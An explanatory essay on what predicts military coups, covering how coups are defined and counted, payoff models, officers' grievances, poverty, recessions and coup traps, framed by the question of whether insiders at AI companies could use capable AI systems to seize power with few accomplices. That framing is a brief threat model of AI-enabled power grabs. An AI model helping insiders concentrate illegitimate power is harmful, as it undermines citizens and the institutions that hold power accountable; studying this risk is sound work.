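# What predicts military coups, and what the findings say about insiders at AI companies

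## What counts as a coup and how coups are recorded

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt to take over a country's government by people who already belong to the state, most often its soldiers. Since the 1960s political scientists have compared countries to learn what makes coups more likely. An older question is why armies obey civilian ministers they could overpower, as they do in most countries and most years. Adam Przeworski wondered in 2011 "why people with guns ever obey people without them", and admitted that he still did not know. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt 2016), a statistical study of the conditions that precede coups, opens with his remark. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver 1996) describes the same problem from the government's side, where civilians want a military strong enough to do anything they ask and subordinate enough to do only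 what they authorise. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025) stresses the importance of norms in the United States, chiefly the norm that civilians have the right to be wrong.

The question now extends to people who control powerful AI, because a few executives, engineers and officials have privileged access to the most capable systems. Some researchers argue that these systems could do the work for which plotters have always needed soldiers and officials. If so, these insiders might be able to take power with very few accomplices.

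### Coups and similar events

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares the definitions in 14 earlier studies, then defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. Many later researchers have adopted this definition. It does not require any deaths, and most coups are bloodless.

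The plotters may be civilians. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to seize power but failed because he could not win enough support in the army. Powell and Thyne include such cases because civilians sometimes start a coup and the military decides later whether it will work, so a list of purely military coups would overrepresent successful ones. The plotters do have to come from inside the state. The 1953 overthrow of Iran's Prime Minister Mosaddeq counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA helped them. Idi Amin's removal from Uganda in 1979 does not count, because the Tanzanian army invaded and drove him out. Lawful pressure does not qualify either, so the list omits the case of the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down during the mass protests of 2008.

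Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators, or their agents, hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed by this rule because its leaders kept Mikhail Gorbachev from power for only three days. Judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require researchers to know what the plotters wanted. The officers who took over Mauritania in 2005, for example, held elections and barred members of the military from standing.

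In a mutiny, soldiers or police defy their own superiors without challenging the head of government. A handful of Nepalese police did this over poor food rations. But a mutiny can become a coup within hours. On 18 August 2020, soldiers mutinied at the Kati camp, ten miles from Mali's capital. By evening they had detained President Ibrahim Keïta, and he announced his resignation around midnight (Chin and Kirkpatrick 2023, *African coups in the COVID-19 era*).

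In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office illegally extends their power. For example, Khaled el-Azm lawfully became premier of Syria in 1962 and then tried to take powers that the constitution did not give him. Powell and Thyne leave out 52 such events because the executive is the perpetrator, not the target. Other researchers include them. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, classed the assault on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup.

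A conspiracy is a coup plot that never becomes an open attempt. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can tell whether they would have gone through with it. Powell and Thyne exclude conspiracies, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments have reasons to invent them.

### Three lists of coups

These choices have a large effect on the totals. Powell and Thyne merged the 14 earlier lists and, after matching up duplicates, had 1,259 alleged coups to check. At least two sources agreed on the date and outcome of 377. They confirmed another 73 from historical accounts and, by searching news reports, found seven that no earlier list contained. That made 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They rejected nearly two thirds of the alleged coups, including 171 for which they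 found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had made an open bid for power, and 153 in which an earlier scholar had counted fighting by rebels. By September 2023, their updated list had 491 attempts in 97 countries. They provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and announced at the same time that larger updates would revise the data substantially.

Version 2.2.2 of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, from February 2026, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups (those that failed) and 281 conspiracies. The total is more than twice Powell and Thyne's, a difference too large to be explained by the few extra years. The Cline Center also includes self-coups and conspiracies, and it counts attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government, while Powell and Thyne count only attempts against the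 chief executive.

The Cline Center's total also grows for reasons that have little to do with new coups. An earlier version, covering events through 2023, had 1,000 entries. Of the 161 added since, according to the release notes, 66 came from cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from a rival dataset, which leaves 48 from the ordinary yearly reviews. Staff also move cases between categories. For example, they first entered a December 2022 event in Brazil as an attempted coup and later relabelled it a conspiracy.

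The success rate also depends on which events are counted. About half of the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data succeeded. In the Cline Center's data, the success rate is 54 per cent excluding conspiracies and 41 per cent including them.

Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) built the rival dataset, Colpus, in *Varieties of Coups D'état* to record who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. Researchers can use this information to separate reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but leave the ruling group in power, from regime-change coups, which remove both. The distinction matters for studying causes, because a general who wants his president's job may respond to different conditions from one who wants to abolish the ruling party. Colpus covers successful and failed coups since 1946 but excludes plots. The same researchers also wrote a two-volume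 *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups D'état* (2022), which describes every attempt so that other scholars can check how they classified it.

Coup lists that follow similar rules can give similar totals. Chin and Kirkpatrick use Colpus data to count 222 coup attempts in Africa since 1946, and the news site Noon Post uses Powell and Thyne's data to count 220 since the 1950s. But the Colpus team used Powell and Thyne's list as one of its sources, so the similarity of the totals is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

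### Plots that never surface

In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) tested how much the standard lists of coups miss. They searched regional scholarship, archives and memoirs on Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Syria has a reputation as the most coup-prone state in the Middle East of the 1950s and 1960s, while scholars often credit Jordan and Saudi Arabia with avoiding coups altogether. Western sources had covered every successful coup, but they were more likely to miss failed attempts and most likely to miss plots and rumours, many of which appeared only in regional scholarship.

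Powell and Thyne had looked for this kind of bias in 2011. They tested whether the alleged coups for which they could find no evidence clustered in particular regions or decades. Neither pattern was statistically significant, and they concluded that their reliance on Western media had not skewed the data. Ben Hammou and colleagues, including Powell, later pointed out that the test could not reveal missing events if Powell and Thyne had used much the same newspapers as earlier studies, because all the studies would have missed the same ones. The *New York Times* alone made up 77 per cent of the sources that Powell and Thyne cited.

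Better regional research can recover some of the missing cases, but not plots whose members lost their nerve and kept quiet. Every dataset omits these. Their number is unknown, but if there were one for each of the 457 recorded attempts, about 25 per cent of all plots would have ended with the plotters in power, half the success rate that the data show.

The gap also makes it harder to identify causes. If attempts are more common under some condition, researchers cannot tell from the data whether that condition led more people to plot or only led existing plotters to go ahead.

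Lists that include conspiracies may also count some plots that were invented. John Chin, who helped build Colpus, writes in *When Are Coups Fake News?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2020) that Cambodia's Khmer Rouge regime habitually fabricated Vietnamese-sponsored attempts on Pol Pot's life.

### The plotter's calculation

Researchers commonly sort the causes of coups into motive and opportunity. Gassebner and colleagues express both in one formula, which they adapt from the economics of crime. It treats a would-be plotter as a person weighing a gamble:

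E(U) = pB + (1 − p)C

Here p is the chance that the coup succeeds, B is the gain if it does, and C is the payoff if it fails, which is normally negative because failed plotters face prison, exile or execution. E(U) is the expected utility, the average of the two payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The plotter goes ahead if E(U) is greater than the value of leaving things as they are.

If success is worth B = 10, failure is worth C = −20 and the status quo is worth 0, the coup is worth attempting when 10p − 20(1 − p) > 0. This simplifies to 30p > 20, so the plotters need a chance of success above two thirds. An officer who expects to lose his post next month might value the status quo at −5, which lowers the threshold to one half. He will accept odds he would have refused before, even though the prize, the punishment and the number of soldiers he has are the same. Harsher punishment raises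 the threshold, to 80 per cent if C = −40 and the status quo is again worth 0.

B, C and the value of the status quo represent motive, and p represents opportunity. Gassebner and colleagues find that scholars justify most of the proposed predictors by their effect on p. For instance, weak political institutions may raise p, and so may a recent coup, because it shows that plotters can organise one. The value of p depends largely on whether plotters can secretly exchange information and reassure one another that each will take part.

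Nobody can observe p, B or C directly, so the formula can organise arguments but cannot produce a risk estimate by itself. One event can also affect several terms at once. For example, a purge of the officer corps worsens the status quo for officers who expect to be purged next, but it may also remove the comrades they would need for a coup.

### Comparing countries statistically

To find out which conditions are associated with coups, researchers usually divide history into country-years, each covering one country for one year. Gassebner and colleagues instead use months, for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, so they can order events more precisely.

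A base rate is how often an event occurs across all cases, with or without a warning sign. The 491 coup attempts up to 2023 occurred over roughly 12,000 country-years, so the base rate is about 4 per cent. Even if a warning sign doubled the risk, about 92 in 100 country-years with that sign would pass without an attempt.

A regression is a statistical method that estimates how the chance of a coup changes with one factor while holding other measured factors, called control variables, constant. For example, poor countries tend to have weaker institutions, so without a control for institutions, their effects might be mistaken for effects of poverty.

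Fixed effects go further by removing every difference between countries that stays the same over time, measured or not. A study with country fixed effects in effect compares Sudan in a recession with Sudan in a boom, rather than with Sweden. It therefore cannot estimate the effect of conditions that do not change, such as a country's colonial past. Fixed effects also do not remove the influence of unmeasured factors that change over time, so the results remain weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would give.

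### The decline from the 1960s to the 2010s

Coup attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s. Powell and Thyne record 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966. Smaller waves of attempts followed in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Africa accounted for 36.5 per cent of all attempts up to 2010, the Americas for 31.9 per cent and Europe for 2.6 per cent.

The later fall was steep in Africa and the Americas, the two regions with the most coups. At the peak in the 1960s, according to Chin and Kirkpatrick, nearly 30 per cent of African states had experienced an attempt in the previous two years. By 2018 the share was below 2 per cent, and 2007 and 2018 were the first years in over half a century without an attempt on the continent. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* counted one successful coup in the Americas between 1991 and 2022. Worldwide, there was an average of about one successful coup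 a year in the decade before 2021, according to Noon Post's account of the Powell and Thyne data.

Coup attempts became rarer but no less likely to succeed. Plotters succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010, compared with roughly half over the whole period from 1950. Eighteen cases are too few to prove much, but one possible explanation, based on the payoff formula, is that when the rewards of a coup shrink or the penalties grow, only plotters with good odds still try.

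The decline also makes the 4 per cent base rate less useful for forecasting. The rate averages over decades with very different levels of risk, so it is too low for the 1960s and too high for the 2010s. The number of coups has risen again since 2020.

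## 1960s and 1970s: soldiers' grievances as the cause of coups

By the time coups peaked in the mid-1960s, scholars already disagreed about whether more professional armies were less likely to stage them. Samuel Huntington had argued in 1957 that professional officers, who concentrate on warfare and control their own training and promotions, would stay out of politics because taking part would divide them and weaken their skills. Samuel Finer replied in 1962 that professionalism could push officers into politics. *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, by Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, sets out his reasons. Professional officers may feel that they serve the state rather than the government in power. They may also clash with ministers over recruitment, promotion and equipment, or resent orders to suppress the government's domestic opponents.

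In the 1970s, those clashes became central to an influential theory that officers stage coups when the government threatens the military as an institution. Such a complaint is called a corporate grievance, where "corporate" refers to the officer corps as a body, not to companies. It may concern the army's budget, pay, status, cohesion or freedom to run its own affairs.

### Sorting coups by grievance

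In *The Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973), the political scientist William Thompson looked for the motives behind 274 successful and failed coups in 59 countries from 1946 to 1970. Kanchanasuwon (1988), in *An Empirical Study of the Causes of Military Coups*, describes how Thompson classified these motives. Some corporate grievances concerned the military's position, meaning its autonomy, hierarchy, cohesion, honour, political standing or monopoly of armed force. Others concerned resources, such as pay, promotions, appointments and the defence budget. Thompson's "not-so-corporate" category covered struggles between military factions, adjustments of personnel, and a residual group of motives from the wider society.

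Thompson found that coups with corporate motives succeeded more often than others. This is plausible, since a complaint shared by most officers gives the plotters more potential recruits and the government fewer defenders. But a higher success rate does not establish that grievances cause coups.

To show that grievances predict coups, Thompson would have needed to know how many armies had the same complaints but did not attempt a coup. Suppose that complaints about pay preceded half of all coups. If half of the armies that did not attempt a coup were also complaining about pay, the risk in a country with a complaining army would be the usual 4 per cent a year, and the complaints would be useless as a warning. If only a tenth of them were complaining, the risk would be about 17 per cent. A study that includes only coups cannot distinguish these two situations. The first may well be closer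 to the truth, because few armies think they have enough money and coups are rare.

Motives are also hard to observe. Researchers know them mostly from what plotters said in broadcasts, at trials or in memoirs, and plotters care how they are remembered. Officers who want more pay have good reason to talk about corruption instead. Donald Horowitz went further than most researchers by interviewing 23 participants in the failed Sri Lankan coup of January 1962, but he still relied on their own accounts.

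Eric Nordlinger made the boldest case for corporate motives in *Soldiers in Politics* (1977). He concluded that the great majority of coups were attempts to defend or enhance the military's own interests, namely adequate budgets, autonomy from civilian interference, and the absence of rival armed forces that might displace it. He also thought the failures of civilian governments mattered. Governments lose legitimacy through corruption, economic decline and political violence, and soldiers called out to control riots learn how much the government depends on them. In the payoff formula, a threat to the army makes the status quo worse for officers, while a loss of legitimacy raises their chance of success because fewer people will defend the government.

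*Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets* tested whether corporate motives were more common in coups against civilian governments than in coups against military ones, as one might expect if officers mainly want to protect the army and a government of soldiers looks after soldiers. Across 229 coups from 1946 to 1970, it found no significant difference worldwide, and only the Asian coups gave the idea any real support. The result counts against the simple picture of soldiers defending themselves from civilians, but it does not refute Nordlinger, because a junta can neglect most of its own army.

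Later researchers who compared large sets of countries had trouble including corporate grievances. Kanchanasuwon studied 109 developing countries from 1960 to 1985 and could not find a usable measure of something like military autonomy. He instead estimated how much the military dominated other institutions and found that countries with more dominant militaries had more coups. This only weakly supports the grievance theory, because a dominant army is well placed to carry out a coup whether or not it has grievances.

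### Ghana in 1966

Ghana's coup of 24 February 1966 illustrates the theory. Colonel Emmanuel Kotoka, Major Akwasi Afrifa and the police commissioner, John Harlley, overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah's government while he was travelling to Hanoi. By then Nkrumah had given the army reason to complain about all three interests on Nordlinger's list.

Nkrumah had built up a rival force, the President's Own Guard Regiment, with Soviet help and had taken it out of the army's chain of command. In July 1965 he had also removed the country's two most senior officers, Major Generals Stephen Otu and Joseph Ankrah. Afrifa and another participant, the brigade commander Albert Ocran, later complained in their memoirs of poor equipment and worn-out uniforms. Ocran also described how inflation and the loss of allowances had reduced officers' real incomes.

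The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others. The government expanded the guard and removed the generals before the coup, so neither claim depends on the plotters' word. The plotters wrote their memoirs afterwards and had reason to justify the coup in them. Hardship in the army was probably real, given the state of Ghana's economy, but it is much less certain that it moved these officers to act.

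In public the new rulers mostly gave other reasons, accusing Nkrumah of dictatorship and of ruining the economy. They may have meant it, as Ghana had been a one-party state since 1964 and was deep in debt. But these were also the reasons most likely to win over civilians, who had no stake in officers' allowances. The junta then chose Ankrah, one of the two generals Nkrumah had removed, as its chairman.

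Nkrumah also gave an explanation that was convenient for him. He thought the cause of the coup was perfectly clear and blamed foreign embassies in Ghana, according to Ruth First's *Political Power in Africa and the Coup d'Etat*, which draws on interviews to reconstruct coups in several African countries, including this one.

When Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew Ghana's next civilian government in January 1972, he openly complained that it had taken away amenities soldiers had enjoyed even under Nkrumah. A researcher relying on public statements would therefore find a clear corporate motive in 1972 and a much fainter one in 1966, but some of that difference may come from what the two groups of officers chose to admit.

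Ghana was also an outlier. In *Analysis of the Causes of Military Coups d'Etat in Sub-Saharan Africa, 1960-1982*, a 1983 report for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Johnson and McGowan counted five successful coups, four failed attempts and 11 plots there, which put Ghana first among 45 countries. This was more military involvement than Robert Jackman's model, the best published statistical model of the time, predicted. The model relied on broad social and political conditions, so causes inside the army could explain the excess, but it could just as well have arisen because the first coup made later ones easier.

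### Institutional and personal grievances

Otu and Ankrah had a personal grievance because their removal ended their careers. It also created an institutional grievance among the officers below them, who learned that the president could end any officer's career at will.

Institutional and personal grievances often occur together, but personal ones are better candidates for the trigger of a coup. A government can settle an institutional complaint by raising the budget or disbanding a rival guard, but neither measure helps a colonel who expects to be dismissed or arrested next week. He has to act before he loses his post and his troops, whereas an army that resents its budget can wait for next year's. Personal grievances are also harder for outsiders to see than disputes over budgets, because budgets are usually published.

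A colonel with a private motive needs accomplices, and he will find more of them if he can present his problem as the army's. He may tell his comrades that the president's favouritism is destroying the officer corps, and he may believe it. Thompson's categories do little to separate private motives from shared grievances, because he counted discontent over promotions and appointments as corporate. One officer's blocked promotion could be put in the same category as a whole corps' anger at political appointments.

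### Senior, middle and junior officers

Coups come from every level of the military, although the idea of a corporate grievance treats it as a single actor. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups from 1950 to 2020. Senior officers led the most, middle-ranking and junior officers led a substantial share, and civilians led only a few.

The best evidence on success rates comes from a separate dataset of 477 military coups from 1950 to 2017. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) divides the plotters by their access to political power instead of by rank alone. Its "elite officers" already belonged to the political leadership, for example as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a junta. All the others, mostly from the middle and lower ranks, are "combat officers". Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both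 times he took part in a coup in Egypt. In 1952 he was a political outsider, so the paper classes that coup as one by combat officers. By 1954 he belonged to the ruling junta, so his move against General Naguib counts as an elite coup.

Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, compared with 29 per cent for combat officers. But combat officers made most of the attempts, 286 of the 477, and their share has risen to two thirds since 2000.

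Albrecht and colleagues argue that elite officers and combat officers want different things. Elite officers may want to push out rivals who share power with them, as Hafez al-Assad did in Syria in 1970. They may also want to stop reforms that would reduce the military's influence, which is how the researchers interpret the removal of Mohammed Morsi in Egypt in 2013. Combat officers receive a salary but have no share in government. Their complaints are closer to those of ordinary citizens, and they are more likely to attack the whole ruling group. The military's grievances as an institution don't perfectly explain either group's coups, because elite officers may be defending their own political power more than the army, and combat officers may be rebelling against the elite officers.

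The difference in success has more to do with organisation. Naunihal Singh's 2014 study separated three levels of the hierarchy. He pointed out that majors and colonels command the units that do the fighting, while generals have authority over the whole army. In Singh's view, low-ranking plotters fail because they lack the influence to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. That appearance matters because officers outside the plot tend to join whichever side they expect to win. A captain can seize a radio station, but listeners may doubt that the rest of the army supports him.

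Part of the gap may also come from selection. A chief of staff can usually wait for a good moment, so the 76 per cent success rate is for coups that elite officers chose when to attempt. It would probably be lower if they struck at random times. Junior officers may have less information and less time.

With the payoffs used earlier, 10 for success and −20 for failure, a coup with a 29 per cent chance of success has an expected value of −11.3. It would be worth attempting only for officers who valued the status quo at less than that, which would require a severe grievance. Alternatively, combat officers may overrate their chances, expect a larger prize, or expect a milder punishment. It is impossible to tell from success rates alone which explanation is right, so the frequency of coups from below does not prove that junior officers are angrier.

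Training can affect both soldiers' grievances and their ability to act on them. Böhmelt and colleagues found that countries with military academies had a higher risk of coup attempts between 1950 and 2004, mostly where the government was not democratic. They suggest that academies give officers shared values, which may conflict with the government's, and a network of classmates they trust. Soldiers without such networks might be just as resentful but unable to organise a plot, which is one explanation for why widespread grievances produce so few coups.

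### Military spending before and after coups

Money is the corporate interest researchers can measure most easily. If soldiers stage coups to get more of it, military spending should be low before coups and rise after successful ones. The economist Gabriel Leon tested both predictions in 2014.

Low spending may provoke a coup, and the coup may then raise spending, so simply comparing spending with coups would be misleading. Leon instead compared successful coups with failed ones, since countries in both groups had officers willing to attempt a coup. He argued that, after accounting for other measured conditions, whether a coup succeeded was close enough to chance to be unrelated to how spending would otherwise have changed. He could therefore use the failed coups to estimate how spending would have changed if the successful ones had failed.

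Military spending rose more after successful coups, by roughly one per cent of GDP. The whole effect came from coups against governments that were not democracies. In *Coups d'état and defense spending*, Bove and Nisticò (2014) reached a similar result by another method. They compared each of 40 countries that had coups with a weighted mix of other countries that had resembled it beforehand, and found that successful coups led to a large increase in the share of national income spent on the military.

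These results fit the grievance theory but do not prove that the plotters acted for the money. A new junta needs the army's loyalty to survive and may have to buy it, whatever its leaders originally wanted.

Leon's other test looked at what came before coups in 153 countries from 1963 to 1999, using five-year periods and country fixed effects. Econlib (2016) reports that an increase of one standard deviation in military spending lowered the average probability of a coup from 18 per cent to 8 per cent. The 18 per cent is for a five-year period, so it is consistent with a base rate of about 4 per cent a year.

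This is better evidence than Thompson's because it includes the periods in which nothing happened and does not depend on anyone's stated motives. Spending is still a limited warning sign, since more than 80 per cent of average periods passed without a coup. It is also an imperfect measure of grievance, because Leon used spending as a share of GDP, which can fall in a boom even if the army's budget is growing, and soldiers may not resent that. Jonathan Powell's 2012 study found no effect of changes in military spending on coup attempts, although it did find an effect of the level of resources per soldier.

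After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, Leon told Econlib that the country fitted the pattern. Military spending had fallen sharply as a share of GDP, the army may have been overstretched, and President Erdoğan had been choosing officers for loyalty over merit. But the fall in spending affected the entire army, so it cannot explain why only a faction rebelled and other soldiers helped to defeat it. Many of the suspected plotters also had a personal reason to act quickly, since they reportedly expected to lose their posts when the council that decides promotions and dismissals met that August.

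## 1990 to 2005: poverty, recession and the recurrence of coups

Most armies have grievances, but coups happen mostly in poor countries, and mostly in countries that have had coups before. From 1990, researchers used new economic data to ask whether poverty and past coups cause further coups. Both claims are hard to test, because coups may also make countries poor, and a country may have repeated coups for some lasting reason that the first coup did not create.

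### Income and coups

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Simply comparing how often rich and poor countries had coups could have exaggerated the effect of poverty, because a coup can frighten off investors and leave a country poorer. The same problem affects research on repeated coups. If coups impoverish a country and poverty leads to coups, coups will recur even if the first does nothing else to make the second easier.

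Londregan and Poole therefore estimated the effect of income on the chance of a coup together with the effect of coups on income growth. They found that governments in poorer countries were considerably more likely to fall to a coup. A past coup also raised the chance of another, even after they allowed for the link between coups and low income. They found little sign that coups slowed later growth.

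In *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), a book extract published by The Globalist, the economist Benjamin Friedman cites "one classic study" which found that each doubling of income per head cuts the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. He does not name the study, but he credits the same researchers with the idea of a coup trap, so he probably means Londregan and Poole. On these figures, a country with an 8 per cent yearly risk of a successful coup would have a risk of 2.4 to 4.8 per cent if its income doubled, and 0.7 to 2.9 per cent if it doubled again.

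These are large differences, but income changes slowly. At 2 per cent growth a year, income per head takes 35 years to double. Poverty is therefore a structural predictor, which can help to identify the countries at risk but is of little use for predicting when a coup will come.

Income is also an unreliable predictor in some regions. Powell and Thyne list 20 coup attempts in Argentina, one of the richer countries in Latin America. *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, a 2014 study by Fabrice Lehoucq and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, covers 18 Latin American countries over the 20th century and finds that coups did not vary with economic development, inequality or growth. One possible reason is that income matters most among the poorest countries, which were mostly outside Latin America.

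### Recessions

A country's income can fall sharply in a year even if its long-run level hardly changes. Friedman reports research on 121 coups and similar irregular changes of power from the 1960s to the early 1980s, which compared the average growth of income per head in three kinds of year:

| | Years with a coup | Years with a major but lawful change of government | Years with no major change |
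|---|---|---|---|
| All countries studied | −1.4% | +1.4% | +2.7% |
| Africa | −2.6% | −0.8% | +1.9% |
| Asia | +1.0% | +1.4% | +3.5% |

Growth was weakest in coup years in both regions, although incomes in Asia still rose on average. A coup in February can slow growth for the rest of the year, so same-year figures cannot establish whether the coup or the weak growth came first.

Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, looked at the year before instead. They began with a mathematical model of a dictatorship in which people outside the government cannot observe its policy choices but can see how the economy is doing, which is a rough guide to how well the ruler governs. In the model, the threat of a coup gives the ruler a reason to choose better policies, and coups are more likely in recessions. Because the economy is only a rough guide, a ruler could be blamed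 for a fall in export prices that the government did not cause.

The model does not clearly predict how a country's income level affects the risk of a coup, and the payoff formula suggests why. In a richer country the state is a more valuable prize, which raises B, but officers probably also live better without a coup, which raises the value of the status quo.

The evidence fitted the model. On average, a recession in the previous year raised the probability of a coup attempt by 47 per cent, which would lift the base rate from 4 per cent to 5.9 per cent. The level of income had only a weak effect. The order of events doesn't quite prove that recessions cause coups, since investors who expect a coup may withdraw their money and bring on the recession.

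Londregan and Poole estimated the chance that a coup would overthrow the government, while Galetovic and Sanhueza estimated the chance that anyone would attempt one. Their findings about income seem to conflict, but both could be right if poverty mainly helps coups succeed. In later tests by Gassebner and colleagues, slow growth reliably predicted attempts, but income did not.

### How one coup could lead to another

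Bolivia was the most coup-prone country in the world for much of the Cold War, according to the Journal of Democracy. Powell and Thyne list 23 attempts there between 1950 and 1984, 11 of which succeeded. Sudan had 17 attempts between 1955 and 2023, six of which succeeded. Researchers have proposed several ways one coup could cause the next.

The simplest explanation for why coups recur is that a coup shows it can be done. Would-be plotters are usually unsure whether other officers will join them, stand aside or report them. After a successful coup, they know that enough of their colleagues were willing to accept one, and they have seen which units mattered.

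A coup may also weaken the belief that the government has a right to rule. Collier and Hoeffler (2005) centre their theory on this in *Coup Traps*. Rebels have to raise money, buy weapons and support an army for years, while coup plotters can use the army the government already pays for. The main obstacle for plotters is therefore the loyalty of other soldiers. A government can build up that loyalty by winning elections or by lasting a long time. A junta that has just seized power has done neither, and others can use its arguments for its own coup to justify the next one. If civilians later return to office, they have to command officers who have already seen the army remove a president.

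Coups also leave officers with grievances. The winners may dismiss, arrest or pass over the losers, or quarrel among themselves about who gets which post. According to The Globalist, the overthrow of Nkrumah in 1966 began a series of coups that gave Ghana five successive military governments in 15 years. The leaders of each new government had their own friends to promote and enemies to remove.

Coups could also, in principle, lead to more coups by making a country poorer. Londregan and Poole found little evidence of this, but more recent research suggests that they underestimated the economic damage. *Uncertain Times*, by Kevin Grier, Robin Grier and Henry Moncrieff, estimates that a successful coup lowers income per head by 10 to 12 per cent within five years, according to a summary by PoliSciData. The main reasons are lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression. Even so, the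 effect on later coups would be modest. If doubling a country's income cuts the risk of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, a fall of 10 to 12 per cent should raise that risk by somewhere between 8 and 25 per cent. A risk of 2 per cent a year, for example, would rise to at most 2.5 per cent, which is too small an increase to explain a record like Bolivia's on its own.

### Collier and Hoeffler's test in Africa

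In a preliminary draft, Collier and Hoeffler tested their theory on African data collected by Patrick McGowan. For 1960 to 2001, the data included 82 successful coups, 109 failed attempts and 145 plots that never led to an attempt. They combined all three into one measure, reasoning that every coup begins as a plot. They also divided each year into five periods of 73 days because some countries had several plots in a year. Burkina Faso, for instance, had three plots, an attempt and a successful coup in 1983.

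The average country had a 2.17 per cent chance of a plot in each period, or 10.4 per cent in a year. Over five years the chance was about 42 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent for a rebellion, which fits the argument that coups are easier to organise.

The time since the last plot had by far the largest effect. Doubling it cut the risk of another by 62.7 per cent. The average gap in the data was just under nine years, so a country with about 17 years since its last plot would have a yearly risk of roughly 4 per cent instead of 10.4 per cent. If this is a coup trap, it wears off over decades. When the researchers switched to ordinary yearly data, the time since the last plot was the only main predictor that remained statistically significant at the usual level.

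The economic effects were much smaller. Doubling income per head reduced the risk of a plot by 14.3 per cent, and raising the growth rate by four percentage points reduced it by 7.5 per cent. Low income also made plots more likely to become attempts and attempts more likely to succeed. This supports the idea that poverty matters most in the later stages of a coup, and helps to explain why the income effect looks much larger in research on successful coups. Growth had no clear effect on attempts or successful coups considered separately, so the African evidence that recessions lead to coups is weaker than Galetovic and Sanhueza's.

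Collier and Hoeffler considered three explanations for the link with poverty. One was greed, since controlling the state is one of the few ways to get rich in a poor country, but countries with more oil, minerals or foreign aid to steal did not have more plots. Another was that plotters might be angry about hardship, but neither inequality nor political repression made a difference. The remaining explanation was that poor states may be too weak to detect and stop plots, which also fits the finding that plots in poor countries get further.

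Collier and Hoeffler's results on military spending conflict with Leon's finding that higher spending goes with fewer coups. Governments that fear a coup may spend more on the army, which would hide any effect the spending has in preventing coups. Collier and Hoeffler therefore used the level of spending they would expect from other conditions, such as past wars and neighbouring countries' spending, and found that higher expected spending went with more plots. They suggest that a larger army contains more groups with resentments or ambitions. Leon's result deserves more weight because he used country fixed effects, and Collier and Hoeffler had not yet corrected their margins of error for the use of estimated spending.

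They concluded that economic growth was more likely than political reform to rid Africa of coups. But income per head in their data grew by an average of only 0.58 per cent a year. At that rate it would take about 120 years to double, and doubling would cut the risk of a plot by a seventh.

### Countries that are always at risk

The rival explanation for repeated coups is that some countries are always at risk. A divided officer corps or weak courts, for example, would produce coups at a steady rate whether or not there had been one recently. This constant risk is hard to distinguish from a coup trap.

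Suppose that there are 200 countries and that coups have no effect on later coups. Half the countries have a 1 per cent risk every year and the other half have a 9 per cent risk. In an average year there will be ten coups, one in the low-risk half and nine in the high-risk half. The average risk in those ten countries the following year is:

(9 × 9% + 1 × 1%) / 10 = 8.2%

The other 190 countries had a quiet year. Of these, 91 are high-risk and 99 are low-risk, so their average risk is:

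(91 × 9% + 99 × 1%) / 190 = 4.8%

A researcher who could not tell which half each country belonged to would conclude that a coup raises the next year's risk by about 70 per cent, although it has no effect. This false effect would also appear to fade, because the average risk is 8.2 per cent just after a coup but 6 per cent among countries that then go 20 years without another. Each country's risk stays the same, but high-risk countries are less likely to go that long without a coup, so they make up a smaller share of the group.

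Collier and Hoeffler reject this explanation, writing that some countries are highly coup-prone because they never escape the dangerous period after a plot, "not because of a fixed effect". But they cannot rule it out, because the regressions they report do not include country fixed effects. They control for income, growth, the time since independence and whether one ethnic group dominates. Any other lasting difference between countries could still make the trap look stronger than it is.

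Another difficulty is that their measure counts the time since the last plot of any kind, including plots the government foiled. A foiled plot neither shows that a coup can succeed nor brings an illegitimate government to power. If foiled plots predict further trouble, that supports the view that some countries are always at risk more than it supports the theory of lost legitimacy. It could still fit a trap driven by revenge, because governments punish suspected plotters and their friends. A nervous new junta may also invent more plots than most governments do. But the time since the last event also predicted actual attempts and successful coups, so invented plots cannot explain the whole pattern.

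Country fixed effects offer a better test because they control for permanent differences between countries. When Gassebner and colleagues applied them to later data, the time since the last coup still helped to predict the next one, so permanent differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But fixed effects do not control for temporary conditions. If a bitter conflict between left and right lasts ten years and causes four coups, the coups will come close together even if none of them caused the others. It therefore remains uncertain how much of the pattern comes from one coup making the next more likely, and how much weight a first precedent should carry elsewhere, including at an AI company.

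### Countries that stopped having coups

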